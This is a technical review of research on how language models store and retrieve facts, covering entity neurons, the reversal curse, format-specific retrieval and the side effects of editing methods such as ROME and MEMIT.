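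An editor can still change one fact in a factored store without changing the others, even though all the facts about the tower share one stored vector. If $W_r$ is the map for the tower's city, the editor adds a change $\delta$ to the tower's vector so that $W_r\delta$ changes the city from Paris to Rome and $W_j\delta = 0$ for each of the other 19 maps. This is always possible if the maps read separate directions of the vector, which requires enough dimensions. If two maps read overlapping directions, changing one answer may disturb the other.

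### Networks that learn the factored form

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, showed that a small transformer can learn a store of this kind. Their facts were random, so the network could not exploit any regularities. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, they proved that a one-layer transformer can recall all $NR$ facts with subject vectors of length

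$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

In this construction, each subject's vector contains a block for every relation, which encodes the subject's answer for that relation. The MLP uses the relation to select the right block. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length of each vector. The facts are stored in the table of subject vectors, whereas in the usual account the MLP stores them.

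They then trained networks on 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training finds this solution. Vectors of length 128 were enough for 16 relations, or 65,536 facts. When they fixed the subject vectors at random values, so that the network had to store the facts in its other weights, it needed vectors of length 512. A simple linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the learned vectors almost perfectly.

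Two interventions give better evidence on whether facts can be changed separately. In the first, Ravfogel and colleagues altered the state just enough to swap a subject's answer for one relation. The network generally gave the new answer and kept its answers for the other relations. In the second, they froze the trained network, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP recalled a substantial share of the new facts, which would have been impossible if it had only memorized the old ones.

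When the vectors were too short to hold everything, the network confused facts about the same subject more often than it confused different subjects. With 16 relations and vectors of length 24 to 48, between 78% and 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% if the errors were random.

The evidence that large language models work this way is only correlational. In three of them, linear probes on the subject's hidden state ranked the right object first for 53% to 55% of the facts the model knew, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers, so the useful vector is one the model computes, not the stored vector it looks up for a token.

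Real models differ from the factored store in other ways too. The early layers build the Eiffel Tower's vector from its name each time, using weights that also process other names, so no single row of weights holds it. An edit at the name's last token acts like a change to that vector, which is why facts about one subject share a key. No single linear map works for relations such as a person's father, so the model may store those answers more like a list or use a more complicated shared computation. Subject heads also add attributes that the question doesn't require, which a proper relation map would leave out.

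### Models that read in both directions

Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens and attend to the whole text, so the subject's state can include the relation from the start. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applied causal tracing to one of them, LLaDA-8B, masking the subject instead of adding noise to it. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 24% of the lost effect, and restoring the MLP layers after it, up to layer 8, recovered 78%. Restoring both recovered 94%.

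In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, 84% of the first attention layer's effect remained when the subject's tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. The margins of error are wide, but the difference is large. The early MLP layers thus look up a mixture of the entity and the wording of the relation. If the object is visible and the subject is masked, the mixture forms at the object instead.

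In such a model, the tower's city and its completion date have different keys even when the subject comes first in the sentence, so the lookup is closer to one key per question than one key per entity. The entity's part of the key still seems separable. In a test that used these states to retrieve the matching fact, removing the relation's contribution from the first layer reduced accuracy in choosing among an entity's four facts to chance, but the states still identified the right entity every time.

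### Neurons for single entities

The most direct evidence for an entity as a stored unit comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience, that one brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother. They looked for single MLP neurons, which they call entity cells, that respond strongly to an entity whatever the prompt says about it. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and scored every neuron at the last token of the name:

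$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation compared with its usual level on general prompts. A neuron scores high if it is consistently far from that level. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, the top neuron for 99% of the entities was in layers 0 to 5.

The search always ranks some neuron first for each entity, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that the neuron matters. To test whether it does, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the top neuron for Obama by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, this kind of test caused a large loss of recall for the matching entity without a general breakdown.

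They also tried to supply an entity through its cell. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave X the average state of many entities and then set one entity's cell to a value typical of that entity. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. The right answer was among the model's top five words for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's cell or none.

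Both tests push the neuron beyond its normal range. Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's normal contribution and adds its opposite. In the second test, Yona and colleagues chose the strength that worked best for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average. The results show that intervening on the neuron can have large effects, and they fit the idea that it gives access to facts stored in other weights.

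A cell can respond to several spellings of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, and "Paris" in several scripts led to another. But different entities share some of the cells in the published list. Japan has the same cell as the Empire of Japan, Madrid the same as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy the same as Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which suggests that the last word sometimes matters more than the entity. New York and New York City, however, have different cells.

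The effect was much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many cells passed the suppression test and how many of those could also supply the entity.

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also supplied the entity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, so ordinary further training mostly preserves the match between entities and neurons. Other model families may represent each entity with several neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

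### Why entities look more discrete than facts

A left-to-right model gathers a subject's attributes before it processes the part of the prompt that determines which one is needed. Transplanting the hidden state at the entity's token into another prompt carries over whichever attribute that prompt requires, such as a capital or a language. In at least one model, suppressing a single neuron affects recall of facts about one person but not another. No experiment in these studies found a comparable neuron for a single subject-relation-object triple. Dai and colleagues proposed "knowledge neurons" for individual facts, but different facts often shared them.

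The evidence that relations are separate units is weaker than it is for entities. Agarwal could transplant the "language of" signal from Japan to France, so some relation signals can be separated while the model runs. But others are hard to tell apart with probes, and whether a relation acts as a clean map depends heavily on the subject's state. The triple seems to result from combining the entity and the relation. It isn't stored separately in the factored store, and in Pythia the answer emerges where the subject's associations overlap with the relation's candidate answers.

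Entities aren't fully discrete either. Subjects with similar names can have nearly identical keys in early layers, and an entity's state contains words for other entities, such as Marvel for "Iron Man". The strongest evidence for discrete entities comes from popular entities in one family of models, and Yona and colleagues tested each entity with only a couple of questions. A model might have no cell for a rarely mentioned person and might recall the little it knows from a few separate associations.

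If entities are a more natural unit than facts, deleting what a model knows about a person should be easier than changing one fact about them. Making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, requires changing the tower's representation in the direction that determines its city without changing it in any direction that affects its height, builder or completion date.

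## Whether one stored fact serves every way of asking

If a language model has one store for all uses of a fact, as a database does, a fact it learns for one kind of question should be available for the others, and damage to the store should affect all of them. Researchers have tested the first prediction by tracking models during training, and the second by disabling parts of trained models.

### The reversal curse

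The best-known failure occurs when a question reverses the order in which the model learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts about made-up celebrities. In 30 of them the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another 30 the description came first. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 30 wordings of each fact. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.1% or less. The training data also presented other celebrities in both orders, so the model had examples of the pattern to learn from.

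After training on the facts with the name first, a model asked for the name that matched a description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Yet a model can easily reverse such a sentence when it appears in the prompt. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

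One explanation is the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a left-to-right model trained on "A is B" practises predicting B from A, but not A from B. Models with other objectives can do better. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had some success by training on every text both forwards and backwards.

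Later experiments count against the view, held by many researchers, that the reversal curse is a fixed limit of left-to-right models. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave each entity its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained ordinary transformers on some facts in both directions and on others in only one. When tested on the missing direction, the models ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means always first.

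When entities have names, the model must build their vectors from shared tokens, and training on one entity can then alter another. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the neuron activations that the names of entities $a$ and $b$ produce in the layer that builds their vectors. If $L$ is the training error, one step of size $\eta$ changes the vector for $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\left(\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + (\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right)$$

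The second term, a change meant for $b$, grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations, just as the side effects of a rank-one edit grow with the overlap between keys. Wang and Sun also suspect that models represent an entity differently when it is the subject of a sentence than when it is the answer, which would leave the two directions of a fact unconnected.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, made progress with ordinary names. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages, adding sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model then answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the extra sentences. The result is fragile, since accuracy was nearly 100% when the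 names were one-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question.

A model that answers in both directions may still store the fact separately for each one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore masked words, so the models practised predicting a name from the words after it. On the invented celebrities, this raised reversed accuracy to 86.4% for a version of BERT and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B. When the training never masked the name that the reversed question asks for, both models fell to 0%. The extra sentences that Ma and colleagues used fit this pattern, since those sentences make the model produce "Alice" as an answer.

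Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared hidden states inside the MLP layers. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the shift from a fact to its reverse from the shift to some other fact. They conclude that the models had probably learned two entries. This evidence is only suggestive, because they took the states at the point where the model is about to answer. The two directions have different names as answers, so the states could differ there even if both directions drew on one stored fact.

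### Whether a fact arrives in every format at once

Questions also differ in what the model must do with a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used six formats, which they call tasks: finishing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four, choosing the wrong answer from two, and judging a statement true or false. They took 230 facts from five relations, such as a country's capital, and wrote each question in ten wordings. They tested 105 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose intermediate versions are public.

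They count a fact as having emerged on a task at the first checkpoint where the right answer's average probability passes 0.6, after rescaling it so that guessing scores 0. For a choice among four answers, this means a raw probability of 0.7. A task itself has emerged once a quarter of the facts have. Let $E(f,t)$ be the checkpoint at which fact $f$ emerges on task $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the earliest at which it emerges on any other task, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the one at which the task emerges. A shared store predicts that

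$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

For example, suppose the model can name France's capital when asked an open question at checkpoint 20, and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30. It should get a multiple-choice question about France's capital right by checkpoint 30.

Elhelo and colleagues set aside 349 of the 1,380 pairs of fact and task. In 174 of these, the fact emerged first on that task, so there was no earlier task to predict from. In the other 175, the model had since lost either the task or the fact on every other task. They excluded pairs for this second reason only when the prediction had failed, which favours the idea of a shared store. Even so, 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs missed the predicted checkpoint, as did 50.3% of 1,074 pairs in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. With cut-offs looser or stricter than 0.6, the failure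 rate ranged from 33.5% to 50.9% across the two models.

Some of these failures would occur even if each fact were stored only once. Picking Paris out of four cities takes less knowledge than producing it, so a weakly learned fact could pass multiple choice long before it passed sentence completion. The results partly match this. Excluding true-or-false questions, which emerged very late, facts that had emerged on a choice task carried over to other tasks in only 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the pair of tasks. Facts that had emerged on a task where the model produces the answer carried over in 40% to 90% of cases. Weak learning explains less well why the model could produce some answers and still fail other formats. But a model that has mastered a format for only a quarter of the facts may not be good at that format yet.

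They also tested statistically whether a single store serves every task. If it does, they reason, the log-probability of a right answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task, so a harder format should lower it by the same amount for every fact. The test rejected this at every checkpoint, and in the final model the interaction between fact and task explained 23% of the variance. But the additive form is a strong assumption. Suppose a well-learned fact has a probability near 1 in two formats, while a weak fact has 0.5 in the easier one and 0.05 in the harder. The harder format then lowers the weak fact's log-probability far more, even if the model stores each fact only once.

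### Masks for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues next looked for the parameters behind each pair of fact and task in four other models: OLMo-2 7B and 13B, and Gemma 2 9B and 27B. For each pair they trained a mask that switches individual MLP neurons and attention heads on or off. They dropped sentence completion and added two-step questions that use the fact in one step, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a given landmark.

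Training adjusts the mask to reduce the sum of several errors. Let $p(f,t)$ be the model's normal probability for the right answer, $p_m(f,t)$ the probability with the selected components set to zero, and $(f^*,t^*)$ the target pair. *Necessity* requires that removing the components destroys the target answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \big(p_m(f^*,t^*) - \tau\big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance level, which is 0 when the model must produce the answer, 0.25 for a choice among four, and 0.5 for a choice between two. For the choice formats, an extra term makes the wrong options more likely, so that the mask changes the answer without breaking the format.

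*Sufficiency* requires the components to bring the answer back. Elhelo and colleagues replaced the subject with placeholder letters, so that "the capital of France" became something like "the capital of xx". They then restored the selected components to the activity they had on the original question. If $\tilde p_m$ is the resulting probability, the error is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \big(\tilde p_m(f^*,t^*) - p(f^*,t^*)\big)^2$$

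*Specificity* requires everything else to stay the same. For removal, the error is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \underset{f'\neq f^*}{\text{mean}}\big(p_m(f',t^*) - p(f',t^*)\big)^2 + \sum_{t'\neq t^*}\big(p_m(f^*,t') - p(f^*,t')\big)^2$$

The first part covers other facts in the same format, and the second covers the same fact in other formats. A matching term stops the restored components from bringing back any other answer, and a last term keeps the mask small. Elhelo and colleagues trained each fact's masks one after another, without letting any mask reuse a component from an earlier one.

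The official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B are presented as a representative case. Removing a mask's components cut accuracy on its own pair by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, while every other result moved by 8% or less. Restoring them recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The pattern was similar across the other relations and models, although in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma the drop was as small as 10% for one format. Even when masks were allowed to share components, the masks for one fact in two formats had only about 5% of their neurons in common. This is more than the 0.4% expected by chance in the same layers, so there may be a small shared core.

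### Units smaller than a fact

If these results hold up, they partly support the idea that facts are stored separately. A small set of components can matter to one fact in one format and to little else that the tests covered, which is more than earlier searches for knowledge neurons had shown. But the unit is narrower than a triple, since an open question about France's capital and a multiple-choice question about it would each have their own set of components. The same evidence therefore counts against a single store for all uses of a fact.

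The separation is cleaner for some formats than for others. Elhelo and colleagues score it from 0 to 1, where 0 means that a mask removes its target completely and disturbs nothing else. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for those in which it chooses or judges one.

The main difficulty is that the training itself made the masks specific. The procedure searches a vast number of possible subsets of neurons for one that affects the target and nothing else. A successful search is weak evidence by itself, as Niu and colleagues showed for knowledge neurons. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they measured the effects on wordings and other facts that the training did not use. This rules out masks that merely fit particular sentences. It is a weaker check on specificity across formats, because the test used the same formats that the masks had been trained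 not to affect. Apart from control questions for the two-step formats, the other facts in the test also had the same relation as the target. A useful control would be to train separate masks for two arbitrary groups of wordings within one format. If this worked, the procedure's success at separating formats would be much weaker evidence.

A model might also have one store for each fact and separate machinery for using it in each format. Elhelo and colleagues argue against this because removing the store should damage the fact in every format, and removing a format's machinery should damage every fact in that format, yet their masks did neither. But the specificity error penalizes masks that do either, so training would steer them away from a shared store even if the model had one. Elhelo and colleagues add that any component tied to both one fact and one format already encodes which fact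 it serves. This is a fair point, but the component could still be a link to the fact and not a copy of it.

The sufficiency test does not settle the matter either, because, as in causal tracing, the restored activity can include information that other weights supplied. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute, and that they do not know how many sets of parameters could serve one pair. Models often have several paths to an answer, so a complete inventory is harder still. The masks also cover only well-known facts that the model could already recall in every format.

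### What reasoning recovers

Models often recall simple facts better if they write out their reasoning first (chain of thought). This is surprising because a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning brought out correct answers that the models almost never reached without it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested recent reasoning models, including versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-5, and found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not state directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest.

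Elhelo and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps partly because it lets the model draw on what it stored for other formats. They tested this by applying their masks both when the model answered at once and when it reasoned first. The figures below are for the countries of landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, and the other models and relations gave similar results.

| Components removed | Drop in accuracy, direct answer | Drop in accuracy, with reasoning |
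|---|---|---|
| Those for the format of the question | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for another format (the most damaging one for each fact) | at most 8% | 11–31% |

Reasoning recovers much of what a mask takes away, and a mask from another format harms reasoning more than it harms direct answers. Both results fit the idea that a model that reasons can reach a fact by several routes. If so, a fact removed from a model's direct answers might return when the model reasons.

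The second row has another possible explanation. The masks were trained to leave other formats intact when the model answers directly, but not when it reasons first. Reasoning therefore tests their specificity under new conditions, and the damage to other formats was considerably larger there. Perhaps the components are less specific to one format than the direct answers suggest. A model that reasons also runs with the damaged components for up to 200 extra tokens, which gives errors more chances to build up. The recovery in the first row is easier to interpret, because the extra tokens should make that result worse.

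### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model may fail a question because it lacks the fact or because the question does not bring out a fact it has. Ordinary training makes these causes hard to tell apart because the model learns a fact and a way of expressing it together. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated them by training in two stages. Most of their detailed tests used Pythia-410M and capitals of invented countries.

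In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries like "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any later difference in how they answered questions about the new facts must come from the first stage.

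When Jang and colleagues trained on five relations together, both copies completed the statement about a new capital almost perfectly, with accuracy of 0.983 and 0.999. For a list entry, "- Capital of X:", accuracy was 0.002 for the copy that had seen only statements and 0.970 for the other. Neither copy had seen that list form in training. A run with capitals alone gave these results:

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
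|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |

The first copy's accuracy on the list entry was still 0.000 after four times as much training on the new facts. Practice with the form helped, even on other material. A first stage with currencies instead of capitals raised accuracy on the list entry to 0.900, and one that paired each country with the wrong capital raised it to 0.639. The end of the prompt mattered most. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's accuracy from 0.000 to 0.948.

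Jang and colleagues also intervened on the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Replacing the state from the list entry with the one from the statement raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. A state from a statement about a different country's capital worked nearly as well (0.951), as did one from a statement about a currency (0.946). Using only a single direction, the difference between prompts like "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", gave 0.921. That direction contains nothing about any capital, so the facts must already have been in the first copy's weights when it scored zero.

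The hidden state during learning mattered too. In another run, Jang and colleagues again trained on plain statements, but during training they shifted the hidden state before each answer toward the one that other forms produce, then removed the shift for testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 0.024 to 0.943, although they had not used that form to build the shift.

A wrong answer in one form is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the fact. Even a sensitive measure can mislead, because the copy that had seen only statements also failed to rank the right capital first among 2,000 candidates when the prompt was a list entry. So Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no likelier than a random one does not prove that the reversed fact was absent. Still, the reversal curse may be a different kind of failure. All the forms Jang and colleagues used name the country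 and ask for its capital, so their experiments do not show whether a similar shift could help a model answer a reversed question correctly.

The same result suggests another reason why facts might not appear in every format at once. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in several forms, accuracy on the list entry for the remaining facts rose only to 0.381. A model at that stage would roughly meet Elhelo and colleagues' standard for competence in a format, which is a quarter of the facts correct, but would still fail on most facts it had learned as statements. Partial skill with a format could therefore produce many of the violations Elhelo and colleagues counted, even if the model stored each fact only once.

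The two studies disagree more directly about how retrieval works. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, one adjustment made many facts available at once, so the ability to answer in a given form seems to be shared across facts. Elhelo and colleagues found components that matter to one fact in one format. Both findings could be right, but for different facts. Pythia was trained on each new capital about eleven times in one wording, whereas a large model's training data mentions France's capital in many wordings, and the model may learn some of them as separate associations. The kinds of question also differ, because judging whether a statement is true takes a different operation from completing it.

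Jang and colleagues' models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the models' size and earlier training may affect the result. After training on statements alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.603 on list entries, compared with 0.048 for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models that have seen many kinds of questions may have less trouble with an unfamiliar form.

If a fact is stored once and retrieved by general skills, editing that one copy should change the answer in every format the model can already use. If each format has its own association, an editor has to change all of them, and an edit tested only on sentence completions could leave the old answer in place for multiple choice. Neither group tested this by editing a fact. Edits often fail on related questions, but either kind of storage could explain that.

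## What else changes when one fact is edited

Researchers test whether facts can be changed separately by editing one and checking the model's other answers. Editing methods score well on the standard tests, even when they change thousands of facts together. But researchers who measured more closely have found damage that these scores don't reflect, mostly to other facts about the edited subject.

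### Thousands of edits at once

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, used ROME to edit CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B. After editing, the model ranked the new object above the old one on 100.0% of edited prompts and 98.9% of paraphrases. It still ranked the old object higher on 77.3% of neighbourhood prompts, down from 85.9% before editing. Fine-tuning matched ROME on edited prompts and paraphrases, but the model then ranked the old object higher on only 7.0% of neighbourhood prompts.

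MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. It finds a key and a target value for each fact, then solves for all of them together. If the columns of $K$ are the edited keys, $V$ holds their target values and $K_0$ holds a sample of ordinary keys, the change to one layer's matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta = (V - WK)K^\top\left(KK^\top + \lambda K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly MEMIT protects the ordinary keys. Unlike ROME, it does not force every edited key to produce exactly its target value. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 8.

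In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, MEMIT inserted 2,000 false facts from CounterFact in a single batch. The score for the new facts rose from 7.6% to 97.4%, and the score on paraphrases rose from 10.5% to 80.3%. The score on neighbouring prompts fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%. At face value, this is the best evidence that facts can be changed separately.

### What the locality prompts miss

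Neighbourhood prompts test only whether the model still gives the old object a higher probability than the new one. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, for example, a model asked which city the Louvre is in would pass even if its answer changed to Lyon, as long as it ranked Paris above Rome.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* proposes comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead, for example by counting how often both have the same most likely next token. To test which score responds to real differences, the paper repeats the 2,000 edits with the protection strength $\lambda$ ranging from 150 to 1.5 million, since less protection should mean more change elsewhere.

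| Protection ($\lambda$) | Old object beats new one | Same most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% |

The usual score barely changed, while the new one fell by about 21 points. At the usual setting, the model's next token changed on almost a quarter of prompts about unedited facts.

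The older zsRE benchmark has a different problem because it mostly tests answers that the model did not give even before editing. Llama 3's answers matched the benchmark's on only about a third of 2,000 prompts. Where the answers differed, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right, partly because some tokens are easy to guess from earlier ones, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the token score on zsRE's unrelated prompts rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, although the most likely next token stayed the same on only 43.6% of them.

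The stricter score can also mislead, because a new next token may only begin a different wording of the same answer. A score of 76.8% therefore does not mean that the model lost 23.2% of these facts, but it does show that the model's predictions can change a lot even when the neighbourhood score is high.

### Other facts about the same subject

Neighbourhood prompts also don't test other facts about the edited subject, where the damage should be greatest according to the algebra of rank-one edits. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FINE-KED, to measure this damage. It pairs each edit with facts about the same subject that do not depend on the edited fact. For example, after an edit changes who is president of the United States, the model should still name Washington as the capital.

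A preliminary test on Llama 3 8B paired each of 1,000 edits with one other fact about the same subject and one about a different subject. All four editing methods tested, including ROME and AlphaEdit, did much more damage to the same-subject facts. On the full benchmark, the unedited model scored 80.9% on same-subject facts, compared with 53.0% after ROME edits and 61.5% after MEMIT edits. GPT-J's score fell from 87.6% to 50.3% with ROME and to 59.7% with MEMIT.

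Nobody has a full list of the facts Llama 3 has learned, so these tests can only sample them. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small models on invented facts. They made up 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each of them five interchangeable names, and wrote every fact as a sequence of three tokens (subject, relation, object). One set of facts spread connections evenly over the entities, while in the other a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in the real world. After training on 20% of the possible wordings, models with 6, 12 and 24 layers answered about 99% of all wordings correctly.

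They then changed facts with ROME and checked the rest. At least 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject kept their answers in every model, but only 17% to 57% of facts with the same subject did. In these sequences the subject always came first, so all the facts about it shared one key. The example prompts in FINE-KED name the relation first, so their keys can differ, which may be one reason Llama 3 lost less.

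The neighbourhood comparison can be misleading because it checks only whether the original object still beats the newly inserted one. In the same experiment, the 12-layer model trained on the uneven facts passed this check for 82% of same-subject facts but kept its original answer for only 25%. For most of the damaged facts, the model gave a third answer that was neither the original object nor the inserted one.

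Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in all six models, the damaged facts about the same subject had relation vectors more similar to the edited relation's than the undamaged facts did (0.59 compared with 0.49 in one model). This fits a factored store whose relations read overlapping directions of the subject's vector.

The other findings are weaker. Editing a subject with more connections did more damage in the models trained on uneven facts, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but such a subject also has more facts that an edit can damage. Damaged facts also scored higher on "distortion", but that score includes how far the edit moved the fact's final vector, so it partly measures the damage it is supposed to explain.

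### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

If damage follows from overlap between representations, the unedited model should already contain enough information to predict it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested this with a simple score. For each fact, they took the hidden state at the subject's last token, in the deepest of the layers that causal tracing picks out (layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). The entanglement of two facts $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their states:

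$$\mathrm{CLARE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

One study sampled 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, edited one fact in each pair with one of five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and measured how much the model's output scores for the other fact changed. The rank correlation between the two facts' entanglement and this change was 0.85 to 0.92 in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and 0.80 to 0.88 in Llama 3. An older method that compares the two facts' gradients reached only 0.39 to 0.47 in Llama 3.

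The figures for Llama 3 are uncertain because a second analysis in the same paper, which was meant to use the same pairs and layer, gives 0.62 to 0.71. Baser and colleagues also chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than random sampling. A rank correlation reflects only which facts move more than others, so it could be high even if most of the movements were too small to change an answer.

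The entanglement score also suggests that editing one fact can affect facts about other subjects. Baser and colleagues mapped 11,427 facts and linked every pair whose entanglement exceeded 0.7. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. These links show similarity between hidden states, not measured damage from edits. Three of the five most connected facts in GPT-J were Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial, so a fact's position on the map seems to depend more on its subject than on its relation.

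The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. The evidence also can't show whether the spillover comes from the editing methods or from how the model stores facts. All five methods write a new value at the subject's key, and subjects with similar hidden states tend to have similar keys. Edits would therefore spill over onto similar subjects even if the model stored the old facts somewhere else.

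### Representation shattering

Some facts belong to a structure, such as the order of the months, and a model may represent the whole structure instead of each fact separately. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied how editing one fact affects such a structure.

1. *The facts.* They arranged 2,048 invented entities in a ring, in random order. Eight relations link each entity to those one to four places away in either direction. They added two more rings with the same entities in different random orders, making 24 relations in all.
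2. *The training.* A two-layer transformer learned from random walks over these links. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts. It did as well on relations that the training data never stated directly, such as the reverse of a known one, and got 79% to 94% of two-step combinations right.
3. *The geometry.* When Nishi and colleagues plotted the model's hidden states for one relation, the entities formed a ring in the right order. The model had learned positions on a ring, from which it could work out answers it had never seen.
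4. *The edit.* They used ROME to change one fact and measured how far the ring had lost its shape.

Suppose part of a ring runs A, B, C, D, and an edit makes C the entity after A. The answer moves one place, from B to C, so the edit has distance 1. If A's answers come from its position, the model could satisfy the edit by moving A next to C, but this would also change A's answers to the other relations on that ring.

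To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues put the distances between all pairs of entities in a matrix, $D_\varnothing$ before the edit and $D_*$ after it, and computed

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|}{\|D_\varnothing\|}$$

The table gives averages for false facts inserted at each distance. The recall column covers facts on a different ring from the edited fact. ROME was supposed to protect these facts.

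| Distance of the new answer from the old | Change in recall (points) | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.91 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.70 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.49 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.42 | 27.28 |

A single edit at distance 2 or more ruined the model. The new fact did not require any facts about the other rings to change, because those rings have independent random orders.

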